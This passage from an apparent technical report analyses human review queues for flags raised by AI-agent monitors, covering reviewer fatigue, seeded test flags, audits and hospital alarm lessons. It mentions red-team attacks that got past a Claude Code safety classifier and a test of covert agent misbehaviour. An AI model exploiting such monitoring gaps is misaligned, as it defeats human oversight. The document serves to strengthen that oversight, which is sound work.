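*SARC* applies a standard formula from queueing theory to estimate how long a flag waits before anyone opens it. If *c* reviewers each clear *μ* flags an hour and *λ* flags arrive an hour, then

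average wait = P(all reviewers are busy) / (*c* × *μ* − *λ*)

The probability that everyone is busy comes from another standard result, the Erlang C formula. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random and that the time per check varies a good deal. For five reviewers who each clear 12 flags an hour, it gives these waits:

| Flags an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
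| 13.5 | 23% | under 1 second |
| 30 | 50% | 16 seconds |
| 48 | 80% | 2.8 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 7.6 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 18 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

Going from 54 to 57 flags an hour more than doubles the wait. A team whose daily average looks manageable can therefore miss deadlines in a busy hour. Even the average wait for that hour understates the problem, because some flags wait much longer than others. At 54 flags an hour, the average wait is 7.6 minutes, but about 28% of flags wait more than ten. These are long-run figures, so a short peak would lengthen waits somewhat less, but the backlog it leaves can last well after the peak.

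*SARC* concludes that companies should set the threshold for flags and the number of reviewers together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and period. If the flags exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Night hours matter even more if the agents keep running after the reviewers go home. With one eight-hour shift a day and a one-hour deadline, flags raised during 15 of the 24 hours get no response in time. If harmful actions are equally likely at any hour, the response probability is at most about 38%, however careful the reviewers are during the day.

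### Choosing a baseline

The best baseline is a measurement of the same team reviewing flags like the ones it will receive. The next best is a published measurement from a similar job. Tables from human reliability methods come last because they leave so much to the analyst's judgment.

For System A and System B, the example uses the rates at which testers in the Claude Code experiment blocked dangerous commands, which were 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 17% rate applies to each reviewer's first 50 flags of the day, and the 5% rate applies to the rest. **These rates are for illustration only**, because the testers were approving routine requests in a test environment, and the 5% may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts.

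Writing down the baseline's conditions helps because the next step adjusts only for differences from them. The testers had one dangerous prompt in a session, their prompts gave no warning that anything was wrong, and every dangerous prompt reached a person.

### Adjusting for precision, volume and override culture

Suppose System B's higher precision makes reviewers take its flags more seriously than the testers took their prompts. Multiplying the 17% by some factor to account for this is risky, because multiplying a probability can push it above 100%. For example, the 17% corresponds to a failure probability of 83%, and HEART's multiplier of 1.6 for unreliable instruments would raise that to 133%.

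Working with odds avoids the problem, because the result never goes above 100%, however large the factor. The odds of a response are the probability of a response divided by the probability of none, so 17% corresponds to 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205. Doubling the odds gives 0.41, which converts back to 0.41/1.41, or 29%.

The laboratory studies didn't test precision below 10%, so no experiment shows how much to adjust for a rise from under 2% to 7.4%. The example therefore makes no adjustment, which probably underestimates System B. If its higher precision doubled the odds of stopping each harmful action, System B would stop 2.3 a day instead of 1.4.

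The step from 17% to 5% already adjusts for volume. For override culture, the main difference from the experiment is that some flags may never reach a reviewer. If the team has muted a rule that produces a fifth of System B's correct flags, the response probability falls from 17% to 0.8 × 17%, or 13.6%. The 17% already includes the effect of the testers' habit of approving, so a further reduction for culture requires evidence that this team dismisses flags more readily than the testers did.

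### Combining the response with the sensitivity

The number of harmful actions stopped is the number that occur, times the sensitivity, times the response probability. Under System B, each reviewer gets about 22 flags, all within the first 50, so

8 × 17% = 1.4 harmful actions stopped a day

Under System A, each reviewer gets about 202 flags. If the correct ones are spread evenly through the day, the average response is

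(50 × 17% + 152 × 5%) / 202 = 8.0%

and 9 × 8.0% is 0.7. System B now stops about twice as many harmful actions as System A, although it flags fewer of them. Both results are dreadful, since at least eight of the ten harmful actions go through under either system.

The ranking can also reverse without any fatigue. The original figure of 8.1 for System A assumed that reviewers had time to check every flag, but that would take 84 hours a day, and five reviewers have 40. They can check at most 480 of the 1,009 flags. If they can't tell which flags look serious, those 480 will include about 4.3 correct ones, and acting on 90% of them stops 3.9 harmful actions, compared with 7.2 for System B. Even with no fatigue, System A would beat System B only if each check took less than about 2.7 minutes.

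The order of the flags also matters. If System B is just System A with a higher threshold, then eight of System A's nine correct flags are among its 108 highest-scoring ones. Sorting System A's queue by score would put those eight near the start of the day. Reviewers would catch 17% of them and have at least a 5% chance of catching the ninth, so System A would do very slightly better than System B. This holds only if the 900 flags at the bottom of the list don't make reviewers less attentive to the top of the next day's list. We can't tell from the experiment whether they do, because it covered single sessions.

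Real detectors can fall between the two. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode. Applied to the same 100,000 actions, those rates would produce about 408 flags, of which 8.3 would be correct, a precision of 2%. Each of the five reviewers would get about 82 flags, and with the borrowed response rates they would stop 1.0 harmful action a day.

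*Measuring the Permission Gate* also tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because file edits went unmonitored. A sensitivity measured only on the actions a detector inspects can therefore be too high for this calculation. If a quarter of the harmful actions never reached System B, its real sensitivity would be 60%, and it would stop 1.0 harmful actions a day.

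### How weak fatigue must be for System A to win

System A's higher sensitivity gives it nine correct flags for every eight of System B's. It stops more harmful actions only if reviewers are more than 8/9 (89%) as likely to respond to its flags as to System B's.

With the borrowed rates, we can change one assumption at a time and see whether the ranking changes:

| Assumption | System A stops | System B stops |
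|---|---|---|
| 17% for the first 50 flags, then 5% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Later response is 2% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Later response is 11% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Response doesn't fall | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Response falls after 20 flags | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Response falls after 100 flags | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten reviewers instead of five | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| System B's sensitivity is 60% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

System A does better only if fatigue almost disappears. If reviewers act on 17% of their first 50 correct flags, they have to act on at least 14.5% of the later ones for System A to tie. That is a relative fall of about 15%, while the experiment found about 70%. The 5% rate is uncertain, but the true fall would have to be far smaller than 70% to change the result.

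Changing other assumptions can also restore System A's lead, but only if the changes are large. The response would have to hold up for about 170 flags a day, the company would need at least 18 reviewers, or System B's sensitivity would have to be below about 42%, so that it missed more than half of all harmful actions.

The ranking is far more certain than the numbers. If both systems' reviewers were twice as good as the testers throughout, both totals would double and System B would still be ahead. System B would also stay ahead if there were 20 harmful actions a day instead of ten, because the reviewers would see almost the same number of flags and both systems would stop about twice as many harmful actions.

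The choice of baseline affects the total more than anything else. The 95% confidence interval around the overall catch rate in Anthropic's experiment implies that System B would stop between 1.0 and 1.3 harmful actions out of ten. That interval accounts only for chance in which testers took part, not for the possibility that professional reviewers of real flags behave quite differently. If they did as well as the clinicians who used TREWS, at about 57% within three hours, System B would stop 4.6. I would quote a range of roughly one to five and treat 1.4 as an intermediate step in the arithmetic.

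Daily results will vary even if the estimate is perfect. With eight correct flags and a 17% chance of acting on each, reviewers will stop nothing on about 22% of days, compared with about 47% under System A. A manager therefore can't judge either system from a week of results.

Counting harmful actions also treats them all as equally bad. The case for System A would be much stronger if the one extra action it flags were usually the most destructive. In the Claude Code experiment, testers were especially poor at catching the commands that the classifier missed, which is a slight reason to expect little benefit from that extra flag.

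### Counting precision and volume twice

Raising a detector's threshold removes mostly wrong flags, so it raises precision and lowers volume. System B has about eight times the precision of System A and about a ninth as many flags, and both differences come from removing the same thousand or so wrong flags.

Suppose a company raises its threshold and the response to correct flags rises from 20% to 40%. An analyst concludes that better precision doubles the response. A similar report from another company describes the same kind of change as a cut in volume, so the analyst concludes that lower volume also doubles the response. If the analyst then applies both factors to a third company that starts at 20%, the predicted response is 80%, when the evidence supports only 40%. For System B, the analyst would predict 6.4 harmful actions stopped a day instead of 3.2.

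The simplest way to avoid this is to treat a change of threshold as one change with one measured effect. To separate precision from volume, the analyst needs experiments in which higher precision did not come with fewer alarms. In the simulated chemical plant of Manzey and colleagues, higher precision came with more alarms, about 73 in a block at 90% precision compared with about 42 at 10%. Response still rose, so lower volume can't explain the improvement.

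The losses from fatigue and lack of time can also overlap. Five reviewers can properly check only 48% of System A's flags, but multiplying the 8.0% response by 48% could count the same loss twice. People who have too many flags often clear all of them quickly rather than study half and leave the rest untouched, and the testers' 5% may already reflect decisions made in a second or two. Unless there is evidence that the two losses occurred separately, the analyst should either cap the number of flags that reviewers can check or use the low response rate.

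### Using an average when the load has peaks

System B's 22 flags a day are comfortably below the point where the example assumes that response falls. Suppose, though, that the flags come in bursts. A reviewer gets five flags on each of four days and 90 on the fifth, which is still 22 a day on average. On the busy day, 40 flags come after the first 50, so the response for the week is

(70 × 17% + 40 × 5%) / 110 = 12.6%

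An analyst who used the average load would have predicted 17%.

The error is larger if harmful actions tend to happen on busy days, and there is good reason to expect this. A faulty update might make many agents misbehave at once, causing a burst of both correct and wrong flags. If all the correct flags come on the day with 90, the response is 11.7%. Lateness would lower it further, as the waiting times above show. The calculation should therefore weight each hour by the number of correct flags that arrive in it, not by its length. If nobody knows when the correct flags arrive, a second calculation that puts them all in the busiest hours gives a lower limit.

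### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer under System B misses 83% of correct flags, a company might have a second person check every flag. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of the correct flags, and the number of harmful actions stopped would rise from 1.4 to 2.5. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same flags.

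THERP's formulas for dependence can all be written as one. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give it as

P(second misses | first missed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

Here *N* is the probability that the second reviewer would miss the flag when working alone, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. THERP's "high" level sets *a* at 0.5. For System B, the second reviewer misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.83, or 91.5%, of the flags that the first has missed. Both miss 0.83 × 0.915, or 76%, of all flags, so together they stop 1.9 harmful actions. Adding the second reviewer gives about half the gain it would if the two were independent.

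The second check also doubles each reviewer's load. Under System B, each of the five reviewers would handle about 43 flags a day, which is still within the first 50. Under System A, each would handle about 404, and the average response per reviewer would fall from 8.0% to 6.5%.

| Degree of dependence | System A stops | System B stops |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per flag | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Two reviewers, none (*a* = 0) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
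| Two reviewers, high (*a* = 0.5) | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Two reviewers, complete (*a* = 1) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If dependence is complete, the second check makes System A worse because it tires the reviewers and catches nothing new. This happens whenever *a* is above about 0.76.

Yang and Park point out that THERP's values for *a* never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them for more than forty years. They made a first attempt to estimate *a* from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of tasks ranged from about 0.2 to 1. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures, so the individual estimates are very rough. The estimates are also for one person failing at two tasks, whereas a review queue has two people looking at one flag. Still, every estimate was above THERP's "moderate" level of about 0.14, which is a reason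 not to assume that dependence is low.

A company can estimate *a* from its own double reviews by solving the formula:

*a* = (*m* − *w* × *N*) / (*w* × (1 − *N*))

In this formula, *w* is the number of correct flags that the first reviewer misses and *m* is the number that both miss. Suppose the first reviewer misses 83 of 100 correct flags and the second misses 76 of those 83. If the second reviewer misses 83% of correct flags when working alone, *a* is (76 − 68.9) / 14.1, or about 0.5.

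### Models in which the reviewer tires

The step from 17% to 5% is a crude model of fatigue, because a reviewer's attention doesn't drop suddenly at the fifty-first flag. Computer scientists have built smoother models of fatigue for *learning to defer*, a family of methods in which an AI system selects which cases to handle and which to pass to a person. Most of these methods, though, assume that the person is equally accurate all day.

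Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, keeps a count *n* of the cases it has passed to the person. Simulated accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *base* + (*peak* − *base*) / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*n* − *h*)</sup>)

The person's accuracy falls from *peak* towards *base*. The parameter *h* is the count at which it has fallen halfway, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With one of their parameter sets and a session of 200 cases, accuracy begins at 90% and reaches 100% after ten cases. It then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100. The person doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh.

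FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to pass to the person, using the case and the count, while keeping the person's share of the work within a set limit. A hard image might go to the person early in the session but stay with the AI later. In tests on four sets of images, Zhang and colleagues found that FALCON was more accurate than four methods that ignore fatigue, whatever share of the work the person did.

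That result shows that a system can exploit a known pattern of fatigue. It is weak evidence of how real people tire, because all the experts were simulated and the curves in the main tests came from the same ranges as those in training. The model also sets the midpoint *h* as a share of the session's length, so a manager can't use it to find out whether response begins to fall at the 20th flag or the 200th.

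Turan takes up the idea of the tiring reviewer and applies it to coding agents, with a simpler curve. An AI model gives each of the 125 actions a risk score, and those above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. After *n* reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. With *C* at 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 items correctly. The probability of a correct judgment then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 60% after 45 reviews and staying at 20% from the 65th onwards.

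A low threshold sends more dangerous actions to the reviewer but also tires the reviewer sooner. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the AI model let them pass or because the reviewer did:

| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
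| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions get through when the system sends everything for review, but only 42% get through when it sends 64%. So more human review can make a system less safe, even if each review costs nothing.

The best share to escalate is still far beyond the reviewer's capacity. Escalating 64% of 125 actions means 80 reviews, more than three times the 25 that the reviewer can do perfectly. This is partly because of the 20% floor, which means that an exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, whereas nobody catches an action that the AI model lets through. If the floor were zero, reviewing a flag at the end of the queue would catch nothing, and the best share would probably be lower. The weak risk scores are another reason, because a model that can't separate dangerous actions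 from safe ones has to escalate a lot of both.

Turan says the decline is assumed, not measured, so the simulation can't be evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, and all its results rest on one person's labels for a single set of 125 actions. The share of dangerous actions missed also depends on the order of the list. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through it, the formula would give about 52% missed under full escalation with a capacity of 25, instead of 57%.

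The general idea has a little experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket oversight, at a false positive rate of 1%. That study used a test of covert misbehaviour by AI agents, and its result could come from choosing better cases rather than reviewers being less tired.

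Turan's curve is still a useful check on the comparison between System A and System B, because its shape is so different from the borrowed step. With a capacity of 25 for each reviewer, System B's 22 flags all get a perfect review and its reviewers stop eight harmful actions. System A's reviewers average 38% over their 202 flags and stop 3.4. System A overtakes System B only if each reviewer can do about 154 perfect reviews a day, which is close to the 170 flags needed under the step. System B is the better choice under both curves, although the number of harmful actions stopped differs widely between them.

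Neither FALCON nor Turan's simulation includes distrust. In both, a review is equally tiring whether the flag is right or wrong, and precision matters only because wrong flags add to the count. A reviewer who has learned over months that 99 flags in 100 are wrong may start each morning rested and still dismiss the first flag. Both models would predict that this reviewer responds well to a short queue of wrong flags, which is probably incorrect.

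## Testing the estimate on a live review queue

The worked example uses borrowed response rates, but a company with a working review queue can measure its own. It can plant test cases, audit the flags reviewers dismissed, study response times or film people at work. Each method can give misleading results, usually in a direction the company can predict.

### Building and placing seeded flags

The idea of planting test cases with known answers predates airport security, where it is now most used. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

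A hospital study offers a good model of how to hide test cases in a live queue. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name, birth date and record number but kept the true year of birth so that the patient's age still fitted the images. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognizing one before that.

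The best test cases for AI flags are probably real past incidents with the names and times changed. Each case should go through the detector first, and only the cases it flags should enter the queue, so that they have realistic scores and explanations.

Reviewers will notice if a seeded flag involves an agent that appears nowhere else in the records, a dead link, or an incident that a colleague described last month. To check for such clues, a manager can ask people who know the queue to pick the seeded flags out of a mix of real and seeded ones. If they do much better than chance, the seeded flags need more work.

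The seeded flags should arrive at random times, in proportion to how often real correct flags arrive at each time of day, including nights and busy hours. Random timing also avoids a weakness of the Claude Code experiment, in which people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach the late prompts.

A seeded flag counts as a success only if the reviewer takes the right action before the deadline. The software should intercept the reviewer's final step before it takes effect, so that nobody stops a working agent or reports an imaginary breach to a customer. Recording the earlier steps shows where failures occur. If reviewers open 90 of 100 seeded flags, judge 60 correctly and act on 50 in time, the response probability is 50%, and most of the failures are errors of judgement.

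### Projected threat images at airports

Airports have run the largest test of this method. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projected one. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was a projected threat in 2.9% of bags.

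The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find the real items, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on the projected images shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats.

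One reason may be that many of the images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The ratings suggest that 34% of projected images have a visible fault or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats projected inside a bag and 65% for threats projected among loose items in a tray.

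Even a minority of unrealistic seeded flags can distort the measured catch rate substantially. Suppose 34% of seeded flags are recognizably fake, and reviewers catch 95% of those but only 60% of the realistic ones. The measured rate is then 0.66 × 60% + 0.34 × 95%, or about 72%.

Test cases also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognize them. The hit rate at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. Screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the data can't separate the two explanations. A company can separate them by comparing the catch rate on new cases with the rate on old ones.

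Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who hears that a suspicious bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A reviewer of AI flags could make the same mistake after learning that a worrying flag isn't a test. When the purpose is measurement, it seems safer to give the results later and for the team as a whole.

### How seeding changes the response

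Every seeded flag is a correct flag, so seeding raises the precision that reviewers experience and may improve the attention it is meant to measure. Suppose a queue gets 1,000 flags a day with a precision of 1%, so ten are correct. If a manager adds *S* seeded flags, the precision becomes

(10 + *S*) / (1,000 + *S*)

The table shows how this affects the reviewer in the earlier example, whose evidence is 20 times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless.

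| Seeded flags a day | Precision reviewers experience | Chance of harm, given the evidence | Days to collect 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 17% | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 18% | 100 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 29% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.7% | 55% | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 69% | 1 |

A reviewer who has adapted to the queue and acts whenever harm is more likely than not would catch this case when 50 flags are seeded a day, but dismiss it in the ordinary queue. The manager would get a precise estimate quickly, but it would be wrong. Even the airport's rate of 2.9% would raise the precision of this queue to about 3.9%.

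Evans and colleagues kept the rate low, but inserting 50 cancers still raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half with cancer, in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. That fits the prevalence effect, though by then they also knew they were in a study.

Reviewers can get more seeded flags right without having better judgement. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students search simulated images for targets, and added test images to raise the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. The students found more of the ordinary targets but also raised more false alarms. In the experiment with the more realistic images, false alarms almost tripled, and the students were no better at telling targets from harmless spots. So a manager should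 also check whether seeding makes reviewers stop more harmless actions.

The distortion may vary with the type of flag. Chen and Howe describe earlier work in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a frequent water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun. If every seeded flag involves deleted files, reviewers may become more alert to deletions but not to stolen passwords.

Adding seeded wrong flags would preserve the precision, but at 1% precision each seeded correct flag needs 99 wrong ones. Seeding ten correct flags a day would then double the queue, which also distorts the test. A better approach is to seed correct flags at two rates and extrapolate to zero. Suppose reviewers catch 46% of seeded flags at ten a day and 43% at five a day. A straight line gives 40% with no seeding. However, the method needs a lot of data. Even with 385 results at each rate, which would take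 116 working days, the 95% confidence interval around that 40% runs from about 29% to 51%.

If the company plans to seed the queue permanently, it doesn't need this correction, because the measured rate describes the queue reviewers will face, provided the seeded flags are as hard to judge as real ones. The correction matters when a company tests for a month, stops seeding, and keeps quoting the result.

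### How many seeded flags are enough

For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* independent seeded flags, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands in the Claude Code experiment, or 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 15.6%. If a company used 100 seeded flags and reviewers caught 14, the interval would be wider, from about 7% to 21%. Halving its width would take four times as many flags.

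This formula doesn't work when reviewers catch everything, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, we can instead calculate the chance of *n* successes in a row, which is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> if the reviewers' true failure rate is *f*. If *f* is 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 4.8%, so 59 consecutive successes are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

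| Claim about the failure rate | Flags needed with no misses | Flags needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

A company that wants to use the process industry's one-in-ten figure for its reviewers could test it with 29 seeded flags. But good teams can easily fail a short test. A team with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 70% chance of missing at least one flag in 59.

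The company has to choose the number of flags and the permitted misses before the test starts. Otherwise, a manager can restart the count after every failed test until a poor team passes by chance. If the team's true failure rate is 5%, ten attempts at 59 flags give it a 39% chance of at least one run with no misses.

Results from the same reviewer also tend to be similar, which reduces the information in the sample. Suppose five reviewers get 12 seeded flags each, and the correlation between any two results from the same reviewer is 0.1. The 60 results then give about as much information as 60 / (1 + 11 × 0.1), or about 29, independent results.

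Scoring individual reviewers takes far more data than estimating a team average. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a rough comparison of groups, took 125 projected images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, took 214. At one seeded flag a week, 214 would take about four years. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends allowing for the difficulty of each image, since a reviewer who gets harder cases will look worse.

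Small declines are hard to detect for the same reason. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which the hit rate at checkpoints fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster. A company would need about 4,400 seeded flags in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from, say, 88% to 86%. It would need only about 100 in each to detect a drop from 17% to 5%, like the one in the Claude Code experiment.

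### Auditing dismissed flags

An audit uses real cases, so it doesn't change what reviewers see, but it has to be large. In the earlier example, System A's reviewers dismissed three correct flags a day along with 1,000 wrong ones. To find 30 wrongly dismissed flags, an auditor would need to check about 10,000 dismissals, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

Auditors can save time by checking a larger share of the flags with high scores, then weighting the results. Over 20 days, the reviewers dismiss 20,060 flags, of which 60 are correct. Suppose 48 of those 60 are among the 2,000 dismissed flags with the highest scores. Auditors check 1,000 of the 2,000 and find 24 mistakes, which they double to 48 because they checked half. They also check 500 of the other 18,060, or about one in 36.

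They have a 71% chance of finding none of the 12 correct flags in that second group, in which case their estimate is 48 mistakes, which is too low. If they find one, it counts as 36 and the estimate rises to 84, which is too high. If reviewers acted on another 120 correct flags in this period, the true share they dismissed is 33%, but the audit would put it at 29% if it found none of the 12 and 41% if it found one. Either figure is still close enough to show that the team has a serious problem. The 1,500 checks take about 125 hours.

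Auditors can miss harmful cases too, because they also read a long run of mostly harmless ones. Including a few seeded cases in the audit sample is a sensible check on this. Knowing the outcome can bias auditors in the opposite direction. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers that range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rereading an old mammogram knows that cancer appeared later. So an auditor should see only what the reviewer could have seen at the time.

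An audit also can't find harmful actions whose flags never reached the queue. To find those, the company has to list the muted rules and standing permissions and sample the actions they let through.

### Response times and video

Most review software records when a flag arrives, when someone opens it and when someone closes it. Any summary of these times has to include the flags that nobody has closed. Suppose reviewers close 80 of 100 seeded flags within the one-hour deadline, taking ten minutes on average, and leave the other 20 open. A report that covers only closed flags would show a ten-minute average response and no late flags, although a fifth of the flags missed the deadline.

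Very short review times can rule out careful reading. If a log takes at least 30 seconds to read and reviewers dismiss 40% of flags within five seconds, they aren't reading the full logs for those flags. They may still be right, since an experienced person can recognize a harmless pattern from a log's first line. Long review times don't show that anyone read the log at all, because a reviewer may have opened the flag and stepped away.

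Video can show what happened in between. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the larger filming study at the Philadelphia children's hospital cost $171,550, or $311 per recorded hour. That is about $15 for each of the 11,745 alarms but about $3,400 for each of the 50 that were actionable. Recruitment took 68 weeks, and camera or memory-card failures spoiled 12 of the 112 recordings.

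People may also behave differently on camera. All 38 nurses agreed to take part, and none said that filming had affected their ability to care for patients. However, MacMurchy and colleagues could not measure the effect of filming because they had no reliable response times for nurses who weren't on camera. Review queue software records response times whether or not anyone is filming, so a company can film randomly chosen shifts and compare them with the others. If reviewers are much faster on camera, the footage is still useful for studying how they work, but the company shouldn't use it to estimate the response probability.

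### Signs that reviewers are paying less attention

Companies can look for decline in the ordinary log between tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking review times, disagreement with the AI agent and requests for further evidence. Each sign has an innocent explanation as well:

| Change in the log | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
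|---|---|---|
| Decisions get faster | Reviewers have stopped reading | They have learned where to look |
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Every case gets the same glance | A better display brings out the important facts |
| Approval rates no longer vary with difficulty | Reviewers approve everything | The agents have improved at hard tasks |
| Reviewers request less evidence | They have stopped investigating | The flags now include the evidence |

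Suppose reviewers approved 98% of flagged actions on simple tasks and 85% on complex ones in January, but 97% of both in June. The approval log alone can't show why. If reviewers caught 40% of seeded flags of matched difficulty in both months, the agents have probably improved. If the catch rate fell from 40% to 20%, the reviewers have probably stopped distinguishing between cases.

Several signs together are more persuasive than one, but they aren't independent evidence, because a single change to the display could make decisions faster, reduce requests for evidence and remove the difference between hard and easy cases. The company should record the dates of software changes next to these measures.

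Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to improve it. A reviewer whose boss complains about quick decisions can leave each flag open for another minute. The average review time then looks better, but the reviewer catches no more harmful actions.

### When to measure again

A measured response probability applies to one combination of flags, agents and people. Four kinds of change should prompt a new measurement:

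- **A new threshold.** The old rate no longer applies, even if the reviewers and the detector are the same. A company can test the new threshold on part of the team before moving everyone.
- **A new model version.** This applies to the detector and to the agents it monitors. After attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, led Anthropic to strengthen the Claude Code classifier, the new version caught about half of the test attacks that the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore change which cases reach reviewers as well as how many. Old seeded cases should go through the new detector, and the company should drop any that it no longer flags. Apollo ran this test on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and a company can likewise keep its seeded cases away from the people who tune the detector.
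- **A shift in the base rate.** This changes the precision even if the software stays the same. Confirmed flags are an ambiguous warning of such a shift. A fall from six a day to three could mean fewer harmful actions or less attentive reviewers, and a steady catch rate on seeded flags would point to the former.
- **A change of staff.** Suppose one of five reviewers catches 80% of correct flags and the others catch 30%, for an average of 40%. If the best reviewer leaves and the replacement is like the others, the average falls to 30%. Results from a newcomer's first weeks may also be too good to last, since the newest nurses in the 2017 hospital study responded twice as fast as the rest.

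The repeat test can be fairly small if the company is looking only for a large drop. With about 80 seeded flags before the change and 80 after, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%. At ten a day, the second batch takes eight working days. The company needs the first batch before the change, so it should seed a few flags all the time. Both batches should use the same daily rate, or any difference in the results may come from the seeding.

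## Changing the flags so that people respond

If a live test shows that reviewers miss too many correct flags, a company can change which flags they see, how it presents them, or who makes the decision. Most hospital studies of such remedies counted alarms and did not measure how people responded. Reducing alarms makes a ward safer only if nurses respond to enough extra true alarms to make up for any true alarms the change removes.

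### Raising thresholds and adding delays

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce hospital monitor alarms, each from a single hospital. In one, a randomized trial in a surgical recovery room, lowering the blood-oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. But true low-oxygen events lasting more than a minute were more common with the lower limit, at 6% compared with 2%. A nurse who hears an alarm at 89% can rouse the patient or give oxygen before the level falls further, and the lower limit leaves less time to do this.

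Because the trial measured patient outcomes, its result already includes the effect of the nurses' response. If they responded better to the rarer alarms, the improvement didn't make up for the later start. But if the same nurses looked after both groups, a quieter room would have helped both, and the trial couldn't have detected that benefit.

A delay makes the alarm sound only if the problem lasts for a set time. Half of the low-oxygen alarms that Joshi and colleagues recorded ended within ten seconds, so even a short delay could remove many of them. In the recovery-room trial, a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by about as much as the lower limit did, but the researchers calculated this afterwards rather than testing it on patients. A delay also postpones the alarm when a patient's oxygen drops suddenly and severely. For AI agents, a delay makes sense for a fault that usually corrects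 itself, such as a burst of failed logins, but not for a deletion that finishes in a second.

Other hospital studies in the review also reported large reductions:

| Change | Effect on alarms | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable lead wires (randomized trial) | 29% fewer alarms for lead faults | None found |
| New electrodes every day | 46% fewer | Not reported |
| Wider limits and new urgency levels, cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase |
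| Wider limits, delays, daily electrodes and earlier end to monitoring, children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | None found |

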